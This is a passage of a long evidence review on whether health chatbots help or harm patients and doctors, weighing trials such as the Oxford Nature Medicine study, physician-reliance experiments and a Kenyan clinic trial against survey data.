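In the main trial with members of the public, people who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people who used a search engine or whatever else they would normally use, but they were worse at naming what might be wrong. This only partly supports the fifth premise, that the result is worse than what people would have had without chatbots. Nobody has yet measured whether people who use chatbots become sicker or die sooner than they otherwise would.

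### Why an error rate is not enough

Bad advice from a chatbot leaves a patient worse off only if she would have decided better without it, for instance by searching the web. If she would have asked nobody and made the same mistake, it changed nothing. The same holds for a population. Let N be the number of people who ask, w the share who decide wrongly after using a chatbot, and v the share of the same people who would have decided wrongly without it. Then

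extra wrong decisions = N × (w − v)

If 120 of 1,000 chatbot users make the wrong health decision, the chatbot's effect depends on what they would have done without it. If 150 would have decided wrongly using a search engine, the chatbot has prevented 30 wrong decisions. If only 80 would have decided wrongly after calling a nurse, it has added 40. An audit of chatbots' answers can't measure how many people decide wrongly with a chatbot, because people ignore some bad advice and some good advice. It also doesn't measure how many would have decided wrongly without one.

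A chatbot can also harm individuals without increasing the total number of wrong decisions. Suppose it misled 50 people who would have decided correctly and corrected 50 who would have decided wrongly. The 50 cases of harm would be genuine, but the total would not change. The documented cases therefore can't settle the fifth premise.

People's unaided decisions about health care are not very good. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*. Laypeople were right 47.3% to 62.4% of the time, and LLMs alone were right 57.8% to 76.0% of the time. The ranges overlap and the studies used different cases, but someone who did exactly what an LLM advised would probably do a little better than someone relying on their own judgment. Researchers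 have to test people using chatbots to find out whether they benefit in practice.

Researchers also have to choose what to compare chatbots with, and a search engine is the obvious choice. Flashman reports in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* that a recurring theme at patient-safety workshops in October 2026 was that patients now ask chatbots where they once used Google.

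### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues published the main trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in Nature Medicine in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient, at home, and said which healthcare service they needed and which medical conditions they had considered in choosing it.

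The first question had five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, and an ambulance. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right option for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants got credit for the second question if they named at least one condition on the combined list.

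Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups each talked to a different LLM: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group produced 600 answers.

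When the researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The gap is smaller than it may sound, because odds are not the same as chances. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, for example, about 47% of the control group would have. The control group was also better at naming the most serious possibilities, which doctors call red flags.

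The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The chatbots did not clearly push people towards more urgent care.

Asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous", as the University of Oxford says on its news page about the trial, but the trial is not good evidence that it is more dangerous than using a search engine. Patients come to harm mainly by staying at home when they need a doctor, and people with search engines made that mistake about as often as those with chatbots. The result on identifying conditions still matters, because someone who never thinks of meningitis won't watch for its other signs or mention it to a doctor.

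The trial found no significant difference, but it could have missed a benefit or a harm of a few percentage points. With 600 answers in each group and about 43% of them right, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is nearly six points in either direction. A difference of a few points would affect a great many people if it held for everyone who asks a chatbot about symptoms.

### Where the right answers went missing

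Bean and colleagues had transcripts of the conversations, so they could follow the correct condition from the scenario to the participant's answer:

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer when it had the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

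Averaged over the three models, the rate of naming the right condition fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the final answer. The larger drop therefore came after the right condition had appeared on the screen.

The problems began with participants' first messages. The researchers closely read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that in 16 of them the first message contained only part of the necessary information. One participant with the gallstones scenario, for instance, didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of these 16 conversations, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

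Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. One participant seems to have held back symptoms on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against them later.

The models also made mistakes. Two conversations went wrong when the model focused on a single unimportant term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, the model began with a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. In another conversation, the model gave part of an American phone number and advised calling the Australian emergency line, although everyone in the trial lived in the UK.

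The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better at picking out the right ones than if they had chosen at random from the model's suggestions. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models did, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

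Two participants who explained their choices seemed to treat the model as a person, and one said it "seemed pretty confident". Participants who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done no better than that group on one question and worse on the other.

In one pair of transcripts, two participants described the same patient to GPT-4o. The patient had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain that can kill within hours. Both participants mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

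The different answers, which Bean and colleagues present as an extreme case of inconsistency, probably arose because only one participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, the classic sign of this kind of bleeding. A doctor would have asked the other participant how the headache started. Even without that detail, a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, so a dark room was bad advice.

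The usual tests, such as medical exam questions, would not have revealed these failures. The researchers gave the models 236 such questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. How well they named conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well people did in the same scenario. This is a reason to be cautious about every test of medical chatbots in which an LLM plays the patient.

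### How far the result carries

The participants were not ill. They earned £2.25 for reading about someone else's symptoms and faced no consequences if they chose wrongly. A person with a real headache has more reason to read the chatbot's reply carefully, and can answer questions about the headache that a written scenario doesn't cover. But real patients may be frightened, in pain or half asleep, and they have to notice their symptoms themselves, whereas the participants read about them in the scenario.

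People may also follow advice about their own lives more readily. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of these, 75% later reported following its advice, although it had no lasting benefit for their well-being. If patients follow medical advice as readily, the quality of a chatbot's answers will matter more than it did in the Oxford trial.

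The control group had an unusually good alternative in the NHS website, which is free, written for the public and easy to find. In a country without such a site, people might do worse with a search engine, and a chatbot might compare better. Few search engines showed AI summaries when Bean and colleagues collected their data, between August and October 2024, so a control group today would probably read a good deal of LLM-written text too.

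Companies have since replaced all three models, so the findings may not apply to current ones. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but doubt that users will necessarily benefit. The transcripts give some support for this doubt. The old models could already answer correctly in nearly 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge would have helped little. A newer model could help by asking better questions and making clear which possibility matters most. But the CARE-Bench results showed that recent models still seldom ask for missing details unless instructed to.

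No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with models from 2026. A larger trial in China could help, but it has no published results. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 adults and finished in July 2025. Each participant read one of 48 short cases, made a first guess, and then consulted either the LLM DeepSeek or a search engine before answering again.

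The trial's results have not yet appeared. The researchers registered the trial four months after finishing it, so the registration can't show that they chose their measures in advance. They also excluded people who finished in under three minutes in the search group or under six in the DeepSeek group. This difference could remove more of the careless participants from the DeepSeek group and make the chatbot look better than it is.

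### When people only have to read the answer

A German trial came close to testing whether people decide better when somebody else types in all the symptoms, as they should if incomplete messages were the whole problem. For *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues recruited 600 people in March 2024 and gave each person one of 27 cases that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that works through a set of questions, and chose again.

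The researchers had entered the cases in advance, so ChatGPT had every detail. Its answer did not improve participants' accuracy, which was 54.8% before they read it and 54.2% afterwards. Among those who saw Ada's advice, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%.

This trial compares using a chatbot with deciding without help, while the Oxford trial compares it mainly with searching the web. Neither trial found that a chatbot improved or clearly worsened people's choice of care. Ada's success also shows that laypeople will take advice from a machine, so a general refusal to do so can't explain why the chatbots didn't help.

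Interviews with 24 other people may help explain the difference. Some complained that the replies were generic, and some felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. They tended to accept recommendations that fitted what they already believed. A long, balanced answer makes this easy because it usually contains something to support either choice. However, the trial used a version of ChatGPT from early 2024, took about four minutes, and did not allow follow-up questions.

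### Chatbots that interview the patient

Google researchers have tried to fix the problem of incomplete messages by designing a chatbot that asks users for context. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Webster, Virmani and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 163 people with health questions of their own. Participants rated this chatbot as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one, and they valued being asked for details even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

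*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, measured the accuracy of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The others interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses, using either the standard questions that doctors learn or questions the model chose.

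The researchers checked the lists against the diagnoses that 1,228 participants reported receiving from a clinician. The versions that interviewed the user were on average 27.6% more accurate than the version the user led. Whether the questions came from medical training or from the model made no significant difference. In a sample of 517 cases, the AI's five suggestions included the reported diagnosis more often than the suggestions of doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors could not ask their own questions.

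This is good evidence, from people with real symptoms, that a chatbot can draw out what people forget to mention. It isn't yet evidence that they make better decisions. Breda and colleagues judged the AI's list of five diagnoses, not what users did with it. Users would still have to choose from the list, and people in the Oxford trial did that badly with only about two options. Breda and colleagues also had no comparison group without AI.

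### Skipped appointments

Outside experiments, the most quoted figure is that 14 million Americans have skipped a medical visit because of AI. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, presents this as a projection from the West Health–Gallup survey of late 2025. Of people who had recently used AI for health information, 14% said it had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days.

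The 14% figure is safer to quote than the projection of 14 million, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) puts the number of adults who have ever used AI for health information at just over 66 million, and 14% of that is about 9 million. A projection of 14 million would require 100 million recent users. West Health-Gallup's page for the question, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, gives a sample of 2,407 people. That is 43% of the 5,660 in the survey, so this question may have used a broader definition of a user.

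The question is worded better than those in most polls because it refers to a provider "you otherwise would have seen", so respondents have to judge what they would have done without the chatbot. But they may not judge this well. Among recent users, 27% gave not wanting to pay for a doctor's visit as a reason for using AI, 21% gave having no time to make an appointment, and 14% gave being unable to afford a visit. Someone who was already looking for a reason not to go may sincerely attribute the decision to the chatbot.

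People skipped appointments after looking up their symptoms long before chatbots existed. Breda and colleagues cite research in which a rise in searches for a symptom predicted a fall in outpatient visits for it. The 14% figure has no comparison group of people who used a search engine, so it's unclear how many of the skipped visits were due to AI.

The survey also doesn't show that the skipped visits were needed. A man who cancels his appointment after learning that his cold will pass would answer yes, though he made a good decision and freed the slot for someone else. So would a woman who cancels after a chatbot explains away her chest pain, a decision that could kill her.

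The same respondents also reported benefits: 46% felt more confident talking to a provider, 22% said AI had helped them identify problems earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. However, 11% said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. All these figures are people's own accounts of cause and effect. The 14% is therefore no stronger as evidence of harm than the 22% is as evidence of benefit, and both are better treated as leads for further research.

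### Chatbots and belief in vaccine myths

In its May 2026 poll, KFF also asked about the myth that vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella have been proven to cause autism. Among people who used AI for health information at least weekly, 35% thought it was definitely or probably true, compared with 20% of those who never did. The gap between the same two groups was wider for social media, at 37% compared with 16%. Both differences remained after KFF adjusted for age, race and ethnicity, education and political party.

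This pattern doesn't show that chatbots spread the myth, because it could appear even if they persuaded nobody. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 adults believed the myth before they ever used a chatbot, and that people who doubt official advice like to look things up for themselves. If 70 of the 250 believers and 130 of the other 750 adults now ask a chatbot every week, then 70 of the 200 weekly users, or 35%, believe the myth, compared with 25% of all the adults.

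Distrust of doctors could lead people both to believe the myth and to use a chatbot. KFF's *Poll* (2026), the news release on the survey, reports that 39% of people without a health provider they trust believed the myth or leaned towards believing it, compared with 24% of those with one. Heavy users of chatbots may also be heavy users of social media. KFF's published list of the things it adjusted for includes neither distrust of doctors nor social media use.

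Chatbots' answers about vaccines also count against the simple explanation. Chatbots did better on vaccines than on any other subject in the BMJ Open audit, and a chatbot that rejects the myth most of the time is unlikely to be its source. Chatbots could still reinforce the belief in people who ask leading questions, and a one-time poll can't rule this out. Researchers would have to survey the same people several times to see whether their beliefs changed after they began using chatbots.

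### Evidence that chatbots help

Experiments can show cause, and some have found that chatbots correct people's beliefs. A trial about the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, which prevents most of the cancers the virus causes, shows the limits of this effect most clearly. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the UK whose children, as far as they knew, had not had the vaccine. The parents' average likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year was 27.4 on a scale from 0 to 100.

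One group of parents saw no message, and another read official public health material for at least three minutes. The other two groups chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and was given each parent's main reason for hesitating to vaccinate. It wrote in its usual style for one of these groups and in short, conversational messages for the other.

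Both chatbots raised parents' intentions to vaccinate compared with no message, by 0.48 standard deviations for the usual style and 0.33 for the conversational style. The official material, which was the same for every parent in a country, raised them by 0.53. After 45 days the effect of the chatbots had gone, while a modest effect of the official material remained. None of the three led more parents to report that their child had received the vaccine.

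The chatbot was better than nothing but no better than a good leaflet, even though it was instructed to persuade and told each parent's objections in advance. If correct beliefs from a short conversation fade within weeks, false ones may too, which is mildly reassuring about vaccine misinformation. It isn't reassuring about urgent decisions, because a person with a blood clot can be harmed by believing a wrong answer for one night.

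The strongest argument for chatbots is that some people have no other help. In the West Health–Gallup survey, 32% of users in households earning less than $24,000 a year said they had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more. Many of these people would otherwise rely on their own judgment, so a chatbot could make many mistakes and still leave them better off.

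That argument is sound, but there is little evidence that they do benefit. People in the German trial did no better with ChatGPT's advice than with their own judgment alone. Most participants were young and well educated, and the trial used an older version of ChatGPT, which may have helped them less than a current one would. But no trial has tested a recent chatbot with people who can't see a doctor.

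Newer models perform fairly well compared with other free services. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, entered ten invented cases into GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the NHS's online symptom checker. Both LLMs recognised all five emergencies, while the NHS checker missed one. The NHS checker did better on the other five cases, where the LLMs sometimes recommended emergency assessment for a kidney infection that didn't require it. Ten cases are far too few to rank the services, and no patients took part.

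### Illness and death

No study has measured illness or death in a population that uses chatbots. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study of self-diagnosis by Zada and colleagues, in which experts and laypeople both judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers to be correct. The review notes that they did not count wrong diagnoses or delayed treatments among patients, so their results show a potential for misleading answers but do not establish clinical harm.

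Earlier research on cancer gives an idea of what the missing evidence on chatbots would look like. *Use of Alternative Medicine for Cancer and Its Impact on Survival* (Johnson et al., 2018) identified 281 patients in an American cancer database who had chosen alternative medicine instead of standard treatment, and compared them with 560 similar patients who had received standard treatment. The patients who chose alternative medicine died at about two and a half times the rate of the others.

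That study had a defined group of people, a comparison group and a record of who died, but it measured the effect of refusing treatment, not of misinformation, because the database did not record why patients had refused. This problem would be harder to solve in research on chatbots, since medical records rarely show whether a patient consulted one.

A randomised trial would avoid the problem but would have to be very large, because serious harm is rare. Suppose that 1% of people with a new symptom come to serious harm, and that using a chatbot changes this to 1.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group would need

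n ≈ 7.84 × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.011 × 0.989] / (0.001)² ≈ 163,000 people

Yet such a change would mean one more person seriously harmed for every thousand who asked a chatbot. A smaller trial could measure a more common outcome, such as whether people with warning signs saw a doctor in time. The study by Breda and colleagues had much of what such a trial needs: nearly 14,000 people, random assignment and a survey two weeks later. But every participant talked to an AI, so there was no group without one for comparison.

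## Effects on doctors and the quality of care

AI tools usually help doctors make better decisions, but doctors sometimes abandon a correct judgment because the tool gives them wrong advice. Researchers know much less about what happens when a patient uses a chatbot before seeing a doctor.

Researchers can measure at least four parts of quality of care: whether the doctor makes the correct diagnosis, how soon treatment starts, whether the patient and doctor agree on a plan, and how much staff time the care takes. A chatbot may improve one part and worsen another. For example, a woman may see a doctor sooner because a chatbot alarmed her about a lump, then spend half the appointment asking about rare diseases she doesn't have.

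### Patients who have already asked a chatbot

Patients may bring a chatbot's diagnosis to their doctor, hide that they used a chatbot, or, like Joe Riley, refuse treatment because of what it told them. Jeffries (2026) reports in *‘That’s what ChatGPT told me’* that two large hospitals, Mayo Clinic and Cedars-Sinai, are adapting to patients who bring diagnoses and questions from AI.

Nobody has good figures on how often this happens. Polls show that many people who ask AI about their health also see a doctor, but not how many of them mention the chatbot, how often the doctor disagrees with it, or how long it takes to correct a mistake.

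Suppose a doctor sees 25 patients a day, and five of them bring a chatbot's diagnosis that takes three extra minutes to discuss. The doctor loses 15 minutes, or about one appointment. If the same five patients instead arrive with a clear account of their symptoms and save three minutes each, the doctor gains an appointment. Without measurements, we can't tell which is closer to the truth. A count of AI diagnoses would also overstate how much has changed, because patients diagnosed themselves long before chatbots existed. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* calls self-diagnosis a routine part of seeking care.

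*More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what patients do. The researchers asked 25 patients in China to keep diaries for four weeks. All had a current health problem and expected several medical visits. Of the 587 entries that recorded a consultation, 478 involved only LLMs, 29 only clinicians, and 80 both.

Much of what the patients described would count as better care. Eighteen of the 25 said that LLMs helped them describe their symptoms accurately, which is useful in Chinese public hospitals, where a consultation often lasts only a few minutes. A woman with an inflamed ear went straight to hospital after two chatbots told her it could be serious. Another woman, who had put off a gynaecological examination because she feared that doctors would judge her, went after a chatbot encouraged her.

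Patients also used LLMs to check their doctors' advice. When a doctor recommended red-light and ozone therapy for one woman's vaginitis, a chatbot told her that one seven-day round was enough. She decided to stop there, and the doctor later agreed that she could. Another woman's doctor told her to schedule surgery on her uterus that day or lose the bed, but she wanted to discuss it with an LLM and her family first. Patients may reasonably want time to think before surgery, and the diary doesn't show whether waiting harmed her.

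The woman with the inflamed ear had also learned the typical symptoms of a middle-ear infection from a chatbot. When she told her doctor she suspected one, he asked whether she was sure about a popping sound, examined her again and confirmed the diagnosis. The chatbot may have prevented a missed diagnosis, but such coaching could also mislead a doctor, because a patient who has just read a list of symptoms may start to notice them all.

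Cao and colleagues did not check whether the chatbots' answers were right. Their participants were mostly young women who already used LLMs, and the study gave them a reason to use one by paying $1.50 for each diary entry that recorded doing so. The diaries are therefore good evidence of how chatbots can change a consultation, but not of how often they do or whether patients end up healthier.

Chatbots may also lead patients to ask for more tests. One woman in the diary study learned from an LLM about a hormone test she had not considered for her check-ups. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) compared 200 cases and found that the tests and referrals LLMs recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended, as we would expect from models that often over-triage. When patients ask for such tests, the doctor must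 either order them or spend time explaining why they aren't needed.

### Doctors who consult a model

In an early study, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians six difficult cases and let half the physicians use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference tools. NEJM Clinician reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although GPT-4 did better when used alone.

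*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) helps to explain why. The researchers built CORA, a system that retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites them in its answers. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions each to 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each citation supported it, and could change their own answer.

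That produced 736 pairs of decisions. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 physicians improving and only one getting worse. The published counts also allow us to work out who was right at the start:

| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both were right | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA was right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician was right | 48 | 31 |
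| Both were wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The physicians corrected 110 mistakes and turned 23 right answers into wrong ones. Seventeen of those 23 changes came after wrong advice from CORA. In the other six, CORA had also given the right answer, but the physician switched to a wrong one, perhaps by accident.

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. They would have scored 94.0% if they had always chosen correctly between its answer and their own, but they had difficulty telling its good advice from its bad advice.

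Citations made it harder for physicians to reject CORA's wrong answers. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought that none of the citations supported CORA's answer kept their own answer 92.0% of the time. Those who thought that at least one did kept theirs only 34.8% of the time (8 of 23). But supportive citations also raised the share of correct advice that physicians accepted, from 34.0% to 76.9%.

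The 34.8% figure is imprecise because it represents just 8 of 23 decisions (95% confidence interval 17.2% to 52.6%). The citations also may not have caused the change of mind. Physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources generously. CORA may not have caused all of the overall gain either, because no group of physicians reconsidered their answers without it, and some physicians might have improved just by taking a second look.

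### A doctor who is right 70% of the time

Suppose a doctor who diagnoses 70% of cases correctly uses a model that is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, both will be right in 595, only the model in 255, only the doctor in 105, and neither in 45. Let *a* be the share of the model's correct advice that the doctor accepts after getting a case wrong, and *s* the share of correct diagnoses that the doctor keeps when the model is wrong. If the doctor never changes an answer they agree on, and never finds the right one when both are wrong, then

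correct diagnoses = 595 + 255*a* + 105*s*

The result depends heavily on how the doctor responds to disagreement:

| How the doctor uses the model | *a* | *s* | Correct diagnoses in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0% | 100% | 700 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 0% | 850 |
| Responds as the physicians did to CORA | 64.3% | 64.6% | 827 |
| Accepts most good advice and rejects half the bad | 90% | 50% | 877 |
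| Always knows which of them is right | 100% | 100% | 955 |
| Finds bad advice more convincing than good | 20% | 40% | 688 |

A doctor and model together do better than the model alone when the doctor rejects more bad advice than good. They do worse than the doctor alone only if bad advice is far more persuasive than good advice, about two and a half times as persuasive in this example. A doctor who accepted half of the good advice and half of the bad would still reach 775.

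However, a model that is right 85% of the time overall may do much worse on rare diseases. If it is right in only 40% of these cases and the doctor alone is still right in about 70%, a doctor who responds to its advice as the physicians did to CORA's would be right about 63% of the time. The model's advice would correct 77 mistakes per 1,000 cases but cause 149 new ones. A doctor who has learned to trust the model on common diseases may not realise that rare ones are different.

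Research on people and AI in general mostly matches the results in the middle of the table. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review of 106 experiments, not all of them medical, in which people working with AI did slightly worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.23 standard deviations). But people did better with AI than without it in 85% of the studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations.

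*Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* summarises Rodman and Zwaan's argument that researchers should ask whether a doctor with AI reasons better than a doctor without it. That is the right question for a patient who will see a doctor in any case. A hospital considering whether to let the model decide alone would also need to know how a doctor with AI compares with the model alone.

### Whether the two sets of errors add up

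*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) reports that W. Michael Brode argued in a late 2026 review in JAMA Internal Medicine that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's "stack" rather than cancel out. If this means that doctors make more mistakes with a chatbot than without one, the CORA results count against it, because the physicians' wrong answers fell from 215 to 128.

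The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a second opinion protects the patient less if both advisers tend to make the same mistakes. CORA was wrong in 20.5% of the cases that the physician got wrong, but in only 9.2% of those that the physician got right. If their errors were independent, the two rates would be about equal. Neither had influenced the other yet, so the overlap probably arose because some questions were hard for both.

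A doctor's mistake can also lead a model to make one. Lopez, Everett and colleagues tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), using 61 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model first analysed a case alone, then was given a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and told to still do its own analysis. When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 percentage points less often on average.

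The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o but close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points without extended reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings, so newer models may be less easily influenced. A good list from an expert raised the models' success by 20.4 points, but that list contained the answer, which some models may have copied.

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Lopez and colleagues included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose, and expert raters judged how much harm each could do. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal suggestions, but only 5.3% in more than half of 20 runs. The models might have proposed some of these steps without the clinician's suggestion. The clinicians' opinions were scripted, so the experiment doesn't show how often real doctors would mislead a model or act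 on its reply.

A trial with 70 American physicians, described by Bihorac (2026) in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, is more reassuring about physicians' reasoning. When the AI had seen a physician's three diagnoses, its answer included all three in 48% of the exchanges researchers examined. When the AI went first, the two lists shared all three diagnoses in only 3%. Yet the physicians' reasoning scores averaged 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI's agreement was therefore weaker confirmation than it seemed, but it did not clearly make the physicians' reasoning worse.

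Doctors also adopt the model's errors. Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Each worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of GPT-4o's suggestions. In one case, the patient had drooping eyelids and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited muscle test results that the physicians had not been given.

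Physicians with the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate ones. Since no group worked without AI, the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. Bihorac describes an earlier American study that included a baseline without AI. When 457 clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure, systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. That AI analysed chest X-rays and was not a chatbot, but the study shows that a bad enough tool can make clinicians less accurate than they are without it.

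These findings make it harder to rely on doctors as the final check on AI. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, points out that American medical boards adopted a policy in 2024 that holds physicians accountable for harm from the AI they use, and that research since then has shown that physicians often fail to recognise its errors. Nobody knows how often the tools doctors use make errors as serious as those planted in the studies. If such errors are rare, doctors who use AI may still make fewer mistakes overall, but they will have less practice at catching the AI's errors when they occur.

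Relying on AI during training could weaken a doctor's own skills, but the evidence is mixed. Bihorac describes an experiment in China that tested fourth-year medical students on one difficult case, a week after those with AI tools had lost access to them. Of the students who had been able to ask the AI for answers, 14.4% made the correct diagnosis, compared with 9% of those who had had no AI and 24.6% of those whose AI had only asked them to explain their reasoning.

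### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from real clinics comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red alert if it finds a problem with the diagnosis or treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an early version, from 2024, that gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it. The tool now gives feedback without being asked, which matters because clinicians rarely ask for help with a mistake they haven't noticed.

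Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose (*This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026). Njeri thought he had a cold, but the AI tool showed an alert about his fast heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she said, the child "would have just gone home".

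*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The trial covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who are not doctors but provide much of Kenya's primary care. Researchers assigned 52 officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. According to epocrates, reviewers who did not know which group an officer was in found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group. ReachMD adds that the AI group spent less on antibiotics.

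Patients did not clearly benefit, however. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. The rate was 2.2% with AI Consult and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes the tool as safe, which is reasonable but slightly stronger than the data support. If about half the patients were in each group, the margin of error was nearly 0.6 percentage points either way. The tool could therefore have reduced treatment failures by about a fifth or increased them by about two-fifths.

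The effect of better decisions on patients' health may also not show up within two weeks. Most people with a cold recover whatever the clinician decides, and a child with an undetected heart defect might seem well for months. The trial is good evidence that AI can reduce clinicians' errors in ordinary practice, but it is still unclear whether this makes patients healthier.

The result doesn't apply to patients who use chatbots on their own. AI Consult works from a trained person's notes, which can include an examination and measurements such as the boy's heart rate. A parent at home might have typed only "fever and a stuffy nose". The tool also comments on a plan the clinician has already begun to form, checks it against Kenya's national guidelines, and never shows its alerts to patients.

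Njeri could also check the alert by listening with a stethoscope. People using chatbots in the Oxford trial had no way to examine anyone. They often left out important symptoms and then failed to choose the right condition from the model's suggestions. A clinician provides some protection against both problems, but a model can still base its advice on a mistake in the medical notes it reads.

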